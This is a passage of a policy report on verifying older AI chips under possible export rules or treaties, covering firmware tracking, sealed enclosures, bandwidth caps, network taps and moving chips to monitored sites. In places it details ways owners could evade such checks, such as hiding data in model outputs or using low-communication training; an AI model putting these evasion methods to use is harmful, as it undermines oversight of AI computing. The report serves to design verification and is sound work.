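The log would begin on the day of the update, so a model trained the month before would not appear in it. Many chips couldn't keep a log at all. For a 90% chance of catching a 1% violation, inspectors would need to draw 230 chips at random in proportion to computing capacity. About 90 of those would be of types that outsiders can't yet rely on to attest, so they would need some other kind of check.

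Nobody has deployed Shavit's scheme on a commercial fleet. It requires more from old hardware than the other two uses do, so it will probably be deployed last.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a real-world test of these ideas, but it is ordinary software and does not change the chip's firmware. Tom's Hardware reports that it locates a chip about as precisely as standard internet services that estimate a computer's location.

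In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether the tool could help prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny, Nvidia didn't answer directly and called the diversion of its chips "a drop in the bucket". On 30 November, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee on export controls three days later. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

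Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. When it takes effect, it will test whether a manufacturer can make tracking a condition of doing business, but not whether tracking works against an owner determined to cheat, because the owner controls the server the software runs on.

Congress may soon require more through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, it is one of three chip-security bills that might go into this year's defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China. The Act had not become law by early December.

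The Act would cover some chips that Nvidia has already sold. An H100 now in Malaysia is exempt while it stays with the same owner, but selling it to another Malaysian company would be an in-country transfer, which the Act covers. The Act would therefore cover more old chips as more of them are resold. An owner could avoid this by renting the chips out instead of selling them.

The Act wouldn't necessarily lead to any firmware updates, however. Rehman quotes a definition under which the security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would decide which to require, and it could require only audits. It would also have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The duty applies only to chips abroad, so it leaves out those in the United States, which has most of the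 world's AI computing capacity.

The US semiconductor industry's trade association doubts that the Act's mandates are feasible, and warned in March that rushing them could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). But Foster, who supports the Act, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account of Nvidia's private view rests on unwritten remarks, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

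Still, Nvidia said in 2025 that a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible, and by the end of 2026 it was requiring one. The association's doubts are more convincing if they concern on-chip mechanisms that have to withstand a hostile owner. Nvidia can easily make an honest customer's chips report their location, but nobody has shown that old chips would keep reporting truthfully after years in the hands of a government that wants to deceive an inspector.

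### Who controls the signing key

Each of these updates gives more power to whoever signs the firmware. Nvidia signs the firmware for all its chips, wherever they are, and is subject to US law. It could sign a version that reported false locations. If licensing were in place, it could also sign one that stopped chips in China from working, and the US government might order it to do so.

China was suspicious of Nvidia's chips before any such updates existed. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could "remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia strongly denied putting in backdoors,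 according to The Decoder.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had other motives, such as helping Huawei. But the questioning came less than three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, and that August Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The proposal to track chips may have been enough to reduce trust in Nvidia chips that had no tracking.

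Requiring both Nvidia and a Chinese institute to sign each update would have limited effect on existing chips. The code that checks Nvidia's signature is a permanent part of the chip and can't verify signatures made with any other key. Nvidia could write firmware that requires a second signature on the next update, but it could also sign a later version without this requirement.

A Chinese owner's best protection is to refuse any firmware version that Chinese experts haven't examined. Nvidia has encrypted its firmware since the T4, so the company would have to give those experts the source code. They could then compile it themselves and compare the result with the firmware the chip attests to running. This would slow down every update, including urgent security fixes, and Nvidia would have to give some of its most sensitive engineering to a country whose companies compete with it. Americans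 inspecting Huawei's Ascend chips would likewise need Huawei's source code.

Hackers can also steal signing keys. In 2022, hackers broke into Nvidia's network and leaked two certificates that the company had used to sign Windows drivers. Criminals then used the certificates to disguise malware as Nvidia software. No evidence emerged that the hackers had taken the keys for GPU firmware. But anyone who obtained those keys could write firmware that any affected chip would accept as genuine, and a key fixed in the silicon cannot be replaced.

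### Flaws that an update cannot fix

A firmware update can't fix a mistake in the first code that a chip runs when it starts, because that code is etched into the silicon. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the startup code of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run any software they liked. Nintendo had already sold millions of the consoles and couldn't repair them with an update, so the only remedy was to put a corrected chip in new consoles.

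Attestation has been vulnerable too, mainly to people who can open the server. In 2025, academic teams used inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from widely used server processors. One team showed that someone could use such keys to make an unprotected AI job appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract the keys that location checks rely on. They propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead, which an owner would find much harder to copy than a key. In small tests, they identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It is not yet known whether the method would still work on 100,000 chips as they age and heat up.

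Petrie accepts that firmware licensing is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that attackers might need expensive equipment and could have difficulty applying the attack reliably to thousands of chips. These obstacles would probably deter a smuggler, but are less likely to deter a government. If an attack took a technician one day per chip, at $500 in wages, defeating the protection on 10,000 H100s would cost $5 million, or 2% of the chips' $250 million price at $25,000 each. A team of 100 technicians could finish in 100 working days.

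A flaw that attackers can exploit through software alone is worse than an attack that must be carried out one chip at a time, because it affects every chip of the same design. If the flaw is in the permanent startup code, no update can remove it. If researchers found such a flaw in Blackwell chips, more than 20 million H100-equivalents would lose their verification on the day it was published, or earlier if a government had already found it and kept it secret. An agreement that relies on firmware should therefore specify in advance what inspectors may do at sites with affected chips.

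## Adding hardware around existing chips

A firmware check is only as trustworthy as the chip that runs it, and outsiders can't yet rely on such checks on A100s, TPUs or Ascends. Inspectors can depend less on the chip if their evidence comes from hardware added around it after installation. This hardware can go inside the server, on the links between groups of servers, or on the cables that leave the building. Devices farther from the chip reveal less about what it is doing, but inspectors need fewer of them.

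### A security processor in the server

The FlexHEG proposals seal the AI chip and its guarantee processor in one enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places this processor between the chip and everything else, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out and enforce a set of rules. The processor's design would ideally be public so that both sides could examine it.

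A server already in use has only a few places to plug in verification hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses three that leave the AI chip unchanged.

| Where it goes | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A spare expansion slot | The chip's memory, including model weights | Other parts of the server could feed it false data, and Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such reads |
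| The server's management module | Power use, and possibly memory | It is off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
| The network card | All data passing between the server and the rest of the cluster | It has to keep up with very fast traffic |

The network card is the most promising of these because it can block traffic as well as monitor it. Before a job starts, the owner would declare which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor would send its list of partners to an outside authority for approval, then encrypt its outgoing data so that only approved partners could read it. An authority that wanted to prevent large training runs could refuse any cluster of more than, say, 1,000 chips. Amazon already fits its own network cards to its Nvidia systems, so replacing a system's standard cards is practical, though large cloud companies would have to give up custom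 equipment they have spent years developing.

A network card doesn't carry the data that chips in the same server send each other, so it can't monitor that traffic. An H100 server has only eight chips, so this gap matters little if the concern is a run that uses 100,000 chips.

The encryption should not slow the chips much. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100's connection to the wider network carries at most 128 gigabytes a second, so encrypting all of it would take 9.6 trillion operations a second, or about 0.5% of what the chip can do. Encrypting the much faster links between chips in a server would take about 3%. Modern network cards also have encryption circuits, which would do most of this work instead of the AI chip.

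### Sealing, cooling and repairing the server

The enclosure has to detect attempts to reach the chip or the guarantee processor. In one design, a fine conductor winds through the walls and a sensor measures its resistance. A battery keeps the sensor working if someone cuts the power. If someone drills through a wall and breaks the conductor, the device erases the private keys it uses to sign its reports. It could also burn out the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne consider this method suitable for retrofits because it requires no change to the chip's design.

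Owners will be nervous about enclosures that can destroy their chips. The chips in a server with eight H100s are worth about $200,000. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a company with 12,500 servers would lose the chips in 12 or 13 of them annually, worth about $2.5 million. If an agreement only requires verifying what chips have done, tamper-evident enclosures and regular inspections can avoid this risk. Destroying the chips is useful mainly for guarantees about the future, because otherwise an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break the seal and keep using them.

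Sealing chips in an enclosure makes them harder to cool. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so eight can produce nearly 10 kilowatts. An enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one can contain the cooler too, but air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a probe, or a closed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

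Repairs are a reason to use small enclosures, which need opening less often. If 0.8% of chips need replacing each year, as on the Delta supercomputer, the chance that an enclosure of *n* chips needs opening within a year is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is 6% for eight chips and 44% for a rack of 72, not counting faults in fans, cables or memory. For 100,000 H100s in boxes of eight, inspectors would have to attend about two openings a day. An owner could delay opening a box by including a few spare chips and running it until the spares were used up. That is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

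### What FlexHEG retrofits would cost, and when they could be ready

Nobody has published a reliable price for a FlexHEG retrofit. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would tolerate spending 1 to 2% of the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political backing. If a data centre costs $50,000 per chip, about twice the price of an H100, that is $500 to $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000 per chip, respectively.

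Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a processor and an enclosure to existing chips or servers would take 1 to 3 years overall, compared with 2 to 5 years for new chips with stronger security. In November 2024, they allowed under two years for designing and testing one version of the added hardware. Under the overall estimate, a serious effort that began in January 2027 would deliver the hardware between 2028 and 2030.

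Installation would also take a lot of labor. Twenty million chips in boxes of eight would need 2.5 million enclosures. If a crew took four hours to fit each one, the work would occupy 5,000 crews for a year. Server makers could fit the same device to new machines before delivery, which would at least stop the backlog from growing.

The prototypes so far cover only small parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures power use in detail and another that uses radio to detect intrusion into an enclosure. Its developers had tested the enclosure only with metal probes. Neither prototype shows that a guarantee processor can control a commercial AI server during an attack.

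Power readings alone are weak evidence of what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average and serving a model uses 20%. A cheater could slow the training to 20% to make it look like serving. The run would take twice as long, which a government might well accept.

Existing enclosures give some reason for confidence. Four devices sold by IBM and the security company Private Machines hold the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken any of them. But someone broke an older IBM device, and Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They can't say how much this would cost per device. A government that spent $1 million to open one enclosure wouldn't threaten an agreement, but the enclosures would be nearly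 worthless if it could open thousands for $1,000 each.

### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

A cheaper approach leaves the servers unchanged and restricts how fast groups of them can communicate. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into pods of about 128 chips. Links inside a pod would stay at 400 gigabits a second or more, while each pod's link to the outside would carry only 1 megabit a second. The pods could still be used to answer users' questions but would be almost useless for a large training run.

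This works because text takes up very little space compared with the data that chips exchange in training. When many pods train one model together, each usually holds a full copy and works on a different part of the data. After each step, it sends out its gradients, the numbers that say how every weight in the model should change, and receives the average across all pods. Scher and Thiergart work this out for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step, each pod must send

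405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 s ≈ 131 gigabytes a second

and receive as much. Meta's figures also show 16 chips reading about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second when the model is in use. A pod of 128 would read 40,000 a second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and the traffic is

40,000 × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes a second

The text that the model writes takes even less, because writing is slower than reading.

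| Traffic through a pod's outside link, in one direction | Per second | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model writes | 17 kilobytes | 0.14 |
| Text the model reads | 85 kilobytes | 0.7 |
| The proposed cap | 125 kilobytes | 1 |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes | 105 |
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes | About 1 million |

Under the cap, one exchange of gradients would take 75 days instead of a few seconds.

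At the restricted speed, loading the model into a pod would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras or inspectors checking its position. At 400 gigabits a second, loading takes about 16 seconds. An operator could misuse this window to exchange training updates between pods, though the pods would have trained separately for nearly 28,000 steps by then. Loading only requires incoming data, so blocking outgoing data during the window would prevent that exchange.

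Low-communication training is a bigger threat to the cap. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before sharing its results. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments in which a model of 150 million weights, trained with 500 steps between exchanges, did about as well as one trained the ordinary way. At 1.1 billion weights, the results were slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. Other researchers compressed gradients 117-fold without harming a model they were fine-tuning. If each method cuts communication a hundredfold, the combined saving is 10,000-fold, which gives the 13.1 megabytes a second in the table.

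The cap would then make training about 105 times slower, compared with about a million times slower for ordinary training. That is still a strong deterrent, but another hundredfold saving in communication would remove it. Researchers have tested these methods only on models far smaller than Llama 3.1, and nobody knows whether the two savings multiply as this estimate assumes. Inspectors would have to revise the cap as training methods changed.

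The cap can't simply come down as training methods improve, because serving models has become faster too. Cankaya and colleagues assume in their 2026 work on network taps (described below) that one Hopper chip can generate 2,000 tokens a second. A pod of 128 would then send out 544 kilobytes a second, more than four times the proposed cap. A common way of streaming answers to users wraps every token in about 200 bytes of labels, which would bring the total to 51 megabytes a second, almost four times what low-communication training needs. So a workable cap would require pods to send bare tokens and let machines outside the pod add the labels.

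A cheater could instead split the model by layers, with each pod handling a few layers and passing its results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 125-kilobyte link would limit this method to about 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, the rate would be about 2,000 times lower than Meta's when it trained Llama.

The cap offers much less protection if most of the computing in a training run goes into running the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it based on how well they turned out. Capped pods could produce the attempts as text and send them to a small uncapped cluster that updates the weights. Pods that generate images or video would also need a higher cap or separate supervision.

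Scher and Thiergart rate the cap as highly feasible within one to two years and expect the equipment to be cheap. Even $20,000 of equipment per pod would cost only about $156 per chip. Inspectors would not need to see any code, data or weights. But they would have to make sure nobody hid another link, because a radio as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

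### Recording what crosses the boundary

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without restricting traffic, so taps also suit data centres that handle video or train models legitimately. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap an individual chip's connections and more feasible to tap the links between servers or racks, though those taps would capture less of the data.

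Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the tap at the data centre's outer boundary. The paper, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link to the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The device receives each packet of data and overwrites parts of its header that could carry a hidden message. It then sends packets on to a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either.
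2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspecting party.
3. The inspected party keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random. The inspected party must put the matching prompts and answers into a secure facility, which runs the work again and checks that the result gives the same hash.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token, and the model sends a 120-token answer to one user and then a 70-token answer to the next. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If inspectors pick that hash, the inspected party has to supply both prompts and both answers, and the facility has to reproduce those 150 packets exactly.

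For a training run, the facility would rerun short segments of the training between saved copies of the model. Scher and Thiergart add that the run should start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. Otherwise, a developer could present one large run as several small ones.

The sampling works as it does for missing chips. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

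Hashes can reveal the inspected party's secrets if each one covers too little data. If each covered a single token, the inspecting party could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Longer sequences are safer, but one specialised chip working for a month could still guess meaningful sequences of fewer than about seven tokens. The Oxford version of the paper therefore recommends at least ten tokens per message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

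Keeping the original data is affordable. A year's output from 100,000 Hopper chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, comes to about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, or €225 a chip. This is meant as an upper bound on the cost of the drives, since compression and better formats could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

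### What still gets past the taps

A tap at the boundary can't detect computing whose results stay inside the building. An owner could train a forbidden model there, and inspectors could notice only when the owner tried to move the model out or use it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore estimated how much hidden information could still leave through the device.

Most of the leaked data would go out in the model's own answers. Computers can round numbers slightly differently each time they run a model, so a check that recomputes the answers has to accept small differences, and a cheater could use these to hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1 kilobit a day.

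That estimate assumes every chip is busy serving users, which would leave none for the secret training. If half the chips trained while the other half served users, the leak would be half as fast, and the same model would take about four and a half days. The remedy is exact re-computation, which requires the owner to log details such as software versions and which requests the chips processed together. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 as evidence that this is possible in a large commercial system.

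Inspectors also need to account for idle chips. If the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can show only enough work to occupy 70,000 of them, the other 30,000 could have been idle or training a secret model. Baker and colleagues suggest using the taps to check that most of a cluster's memory contains known data, such as random numbers or the weights of a declared model, which would leave too little memory to hold a secret one.

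Taps on the optical links inside a data centre would show more than taps at its boundary. They would record random samples of the gradients and other data that chips exchange, so they could reveal a secret training run while it was still going on. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that boundary taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of a data centre, and internal taps 0.2 to 1.5%. At $50,000 per chip, that is under $5 a chip for boundary taps and $100 to $750 for internal ones.

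Optical fibre is relatively easy to tap, because a piece of glass can split off some of the light. Tapping copper cables, which connect many chips within a rack, requires electronics that receive the signal and resend it. Cankaya expects copper taps to be costly and to take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could start. They would also require help from companies that make switches or signal repeaters.

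The boundary device exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. The boundary of the 100,000-chip site above would carry about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Suitable hardware should close most of the gap. Stock exchanges already use taps that record every trade, and other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. But nobody has yet shown that the parts work together or asked specialists to try to defeat them.

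### Doing without trusted chips

A FlexHEG device requires both sides to trust the same guarantee processor. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya recommends giving such projects much lower priority. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A saboteur can alter a circuit in ways that are nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope.

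In the proposed alternative, each side uses processors that it trusts and watches what the other side's processors send. The inspecting party supplies the processor that computes the hashes. An optical splitter gives the inspected party a copy of everything this processor sends, so the inspected party can compute the hashes itself and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. The inspected party supplies the equipment that controls when the hashes go out, and another splitter lets the inspecting party check that nobody altered them. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are simple optical parts that either side can take apart.

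The device also needs random numbers to overwrite packet headers, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

Re-computation can use ordinary AI chips even if nobody trusts them. A simple processor gives such a chip the inputs of a sampled job but withholds the result that the inspected party reported. The processor then compares the two results. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it has no access to the reported result. Each side would run its own equipment in the facility and control what could leave.

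I find this argument convincing

 as far as processors are concerned, but it moves much of the burden onto the building. Inspectors have to be sure that every signal leaves through a tapped cable, when the owner controls the walls, the wiring and the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the possible hidden channels, such as radio signals, are finite in number and that defenders can cover them all. The author calls this a strong claim and invites readers to find gaps in the list.

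The secure facility could also take longer than the taps. Scher and Thiergart estimate 1 to 6 years for a data centre that both sides trust to re-run sensitive work, and say it might need new chips. Cankaya's design is meant to work without new chips, but nobody has built it. Taps would still be worth installing first, because inspectors could collect hashes immediately and check them once the facility was ready. The inspected party would have to keep its data until then.

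### Comparing the three retrofits

The costs below again assume a data centre that costs $50,000 per chip.

| | Security processor and enclosure | Bandwidth cap | Boundary taps and re-computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 1 to 3 years, plus installation | 1 to 2 years | Months for a demonstration; 1 to 6 years for a trusted facility |
| Cost per chip | Unknown; owners might tolerate $500 to $2,500 | About $156 if a pod's equipment costs $20,000 | Under $5 for taps and up to €225 for storage, plus the facility |
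| Access required | Opening every server once, then visits for checks and repairs | Cameras and inspections of network equipment | Constant control of the building, and sampled data inside the facility |
| What it misses | Traffic within a server, if it uses the network card; attacks that defeat the enclosure | Training that consists mostly of running models; hidden links | Work whose results stay inside; small leaks in the model's answers |

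The cap and the boundary taps work well together at a large site that only serves text. The cap makes a secret training run across pods very slow, and the taps make it harder to get the results out. A site that trains models legitimately can't use the cap and would need internal taps instead. The enclosure is most useful where inspectors can visit only occasionally, but it depends more on unfinished technology than the other retrofits do.

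### Are monitored legacy chips as verifiable as compliant ones?

Supporters of outside monitoring sometimes suggest that it makes special chips unnecessary, and they have a good case when the goal is to verify what a chip has computed. Re-running a sample of real work gives inspectors more information than a log of operations kept by the chip, and it doesn't depend on Nvidia or Huawei being honest. Inspectors can also see the size of a cluster from its cables. Even special chips might need some outside monitoring, because a state could find a security flaw in them and keep it secret.

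Cameras can show that an H100 is still in its rack, but once someone carries it out of the building, the monitoring equipment can no longer track or restrict it. A compliant chip could still report its location, or stop working when its licence expired. Compliant chips would have the same advantage if a government expelled the inspectors. The government could remove the caps and taps from its legacy chips within days and use them all for training, unless they were in enclosures that destroyed them first.

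Outside monitoring also costs more per chip at small sites. If cameras, guards and inspectors cost $1 million a year per site, the annual cost is $10 per chip at a site with 100,000 chips and $2,000 per chip at a site with 500. A university with 50 A100s would pay $20,000 per chip every year, more than the chips are worth, so moving them to a site that inspectors already watch would make more sense.

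## Moving old chips to declared sites or retiring them

The main cost of moving chips to a site that inspectors already watch is hosting them there. At Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour, hosting an A100 in a commercial data centre costs about $3,500 a year. A government could host a university's 50 A100s at its own expense for about $175,000 a year, less than a fifth of the $1 million assumed for watching them where they are. The two costs are equal at about 285 chips. If the owner pays for hosting, moving makes sense for larger clusters too.

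Moving chips is also a good option when a firmware update can't make them verifiable, as with A100s, or when their owner can't host inspectors. A hospital may keep its GPUs in the same room as patient records, and a small firm's landlord may not allow cameras. But a cluster of 20,000 H100s already occupies a building designed for it, so bringing the monitoring equipment to the chips makes more sense.

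### Moving chips without losing track of them

A move would have five steps:

1. **Declare.** The owner lists each chip's model, serial number, location and condition. Inspectors compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records.
2. **Test and tag.** Before anyone unplugs a server, inspectors run a known calculation on every chip to confirm that it is genuine and works. They record both the serial number on the label and the one the chip reports electronically, then put a numbered tamper-evident seal on the server.
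3. **Ship.** The servers travel in sealed containers with an escort, and everyone who takes charge of them signs for them.
4. **Reinstall or store.** Inspectors check the seals at the declared site and repeat the test. Chips that will stay in use join a monitored cluster. The rest go into locked racks without power cables.
5. **Reconcile.** Inspectors compare arrivals with departures and update the inventory. If 50 chips left and 49 arrived, the missing one counts as unaccounted for until someone produces it.

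Unpowered storage is useful when nobody has yet agreed how to monitor a type of chip, though the owner can't use the stored chips. Inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are there and switched off, which reveals nothing about the owner's work.

### The draft treaty's Article V

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI, that would make consolidation compulsory. The treaty aims to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability, so it is stricter than many agreements would need to be.

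Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have fast enough links between their servers. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but three in the same building would not.

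The memory limit matters for older chips. Fifty 80-gigabyte A100s have slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, while the H100s have 1,280. Article V would therefore cover the university with 50 A100s. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the related book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have exempted the university because it counted only computing capacity.

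Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are, but owners could not split a large cluster to qualify, link small ones together, or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

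The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft treaty's own implementation plan. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues say that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. With the 120-day deadline, almost every party would be in breach after four months, which would be a bad start for the treaty.

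Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay in place with added monitoring, while those below 1,000 would move to a larger site.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for consolidating chips. They see destroying all current chips as the only feasible alternative, because the chips' security is so limited. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

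They chose the threshold of 16 partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take on an exempt cluster. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. If 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, that takes

10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years. An agreement with a limit ten times as high could exempt clusters of up to 160 H100s on the same reasoning, and far fewer universities would have to move anything. Better algorithms push the other way. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years of that, 16 H100s could do what had taken 144. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

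### Paying owners to move

Governments could get some owners to move or give up their old chips without compelling them. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small startups that put their chips in large data centres. Governments could also offer these institutions cheap shared computing so that they don't need their own chips. The draft treaty also includes subsidised electricity as an incentive, and would let governments buy chips outright and install them at monitored sites.

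These payments could begin under national law, years before any treaty, and would reduce the number of places inspectors had to visit. But they would do little to persuade owners with something to hide. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary schemes can't reassure rival states, because each would assume the other was holding chips back. It would be sensible to pay volunteers first and set a compulsory deadline later, so that investigators have fewer owners to investigate.

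### Objections to consolidation

The direct cost of a move is modest. At the rental price reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), two weeks out of service would cost an H100's owner about $920 in rent, or less than 4% of the chip's value. Finding room may be harder, because declared sites need spare space and power, and Scher and colleagues expect that some would have to expand first.

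Most users could work with their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. A factory that needs an answer within milliseconds could not, and some hospitals may be unable to send patient data elsewhere. Such users could keep a few chips on site, below the threshold.

Owners will also object that the government is taking their property. The draft lets them keep ownership and use their chips for permitted work. If the US government did take chips, the Constitution's Takings Clause would require it to pay compensation, so a forced purchase would be possible but expensive.

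Military chips are a harder problem, because neither the United States nor China will readily admit foreign inspectors to a classified site. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason. The earlier version of the draft would let inspectors treat clusters differently according to their importance for national security. Such differences are probably unavoidable, but the agreement should cap the number of military chips that get special treatment, because otherwise a state could call any cluster military.

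Some critics worry that centralising chips would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips and chip tracking, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse. That will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. A broader reply is that moving a chip doesn't change who owns it. But whoever runs the building can still disconnect an owner's chips, so a university that criticises its government would be at greater risk of losing access than before. Owners should at least be able to choose among several hosts and appeal to a court.

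A government may also fear that moving its chips to declared sites would give its rivals a list of targets. This exposure is partly deliberate, since the draft uses the threat of disabling a violator's chips as a deterrent. A country that withdrew would have to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. However, intelligence services can probably already find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. If small clusters hold 5% of a country's capacity, consolidating them raises the share at known large sites from 95% to 100%. The objection is much stronger if the chips go abroad. Scher and colleagues mention placing key infrastructure in third countries so that others could confiscate it if a country withdrew, and few governments would accept that.

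### Buying back and destroying old chips

A chip needs no further monitoring once inspectors have watched it being destroyed. Owners receive cash for their old chips in a buy-back, or compliant chips in an exchange. In both cases, the old chips have to be destroyed so that they can't be resold.

Under Article V, broken and surplus chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies that they have been destroyed, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Inspectors would test each chip, match its serial number to the inventory, watch a machine shred the processor and its memory, and issue a certificate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships to be scrapped, and a chip agreement could list chips by serial number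 in the same way.

A buy-back would cost less if owners could keep the rest of the server. For example, each eight-chip server in one A100 cluster recently for sale also has a terabyte of ordinary memory, which is valuable during the current shortage.

The shortage also makes this a bad time to buy old chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) reports that used B200s, a Blackwell model, were selling at 158% of their original price. A resale price index from the data company Barkr rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026. In Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, CoreWeave's chief executive says that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately found a new customer at 95% of the original price.

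Smuggled chips sell for even more in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 per chip if a server holds eight. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices for newer hardware five to six times those in the United States. A buy-back at American prices would attract honest American owners but hardly anyone who can sell in China.

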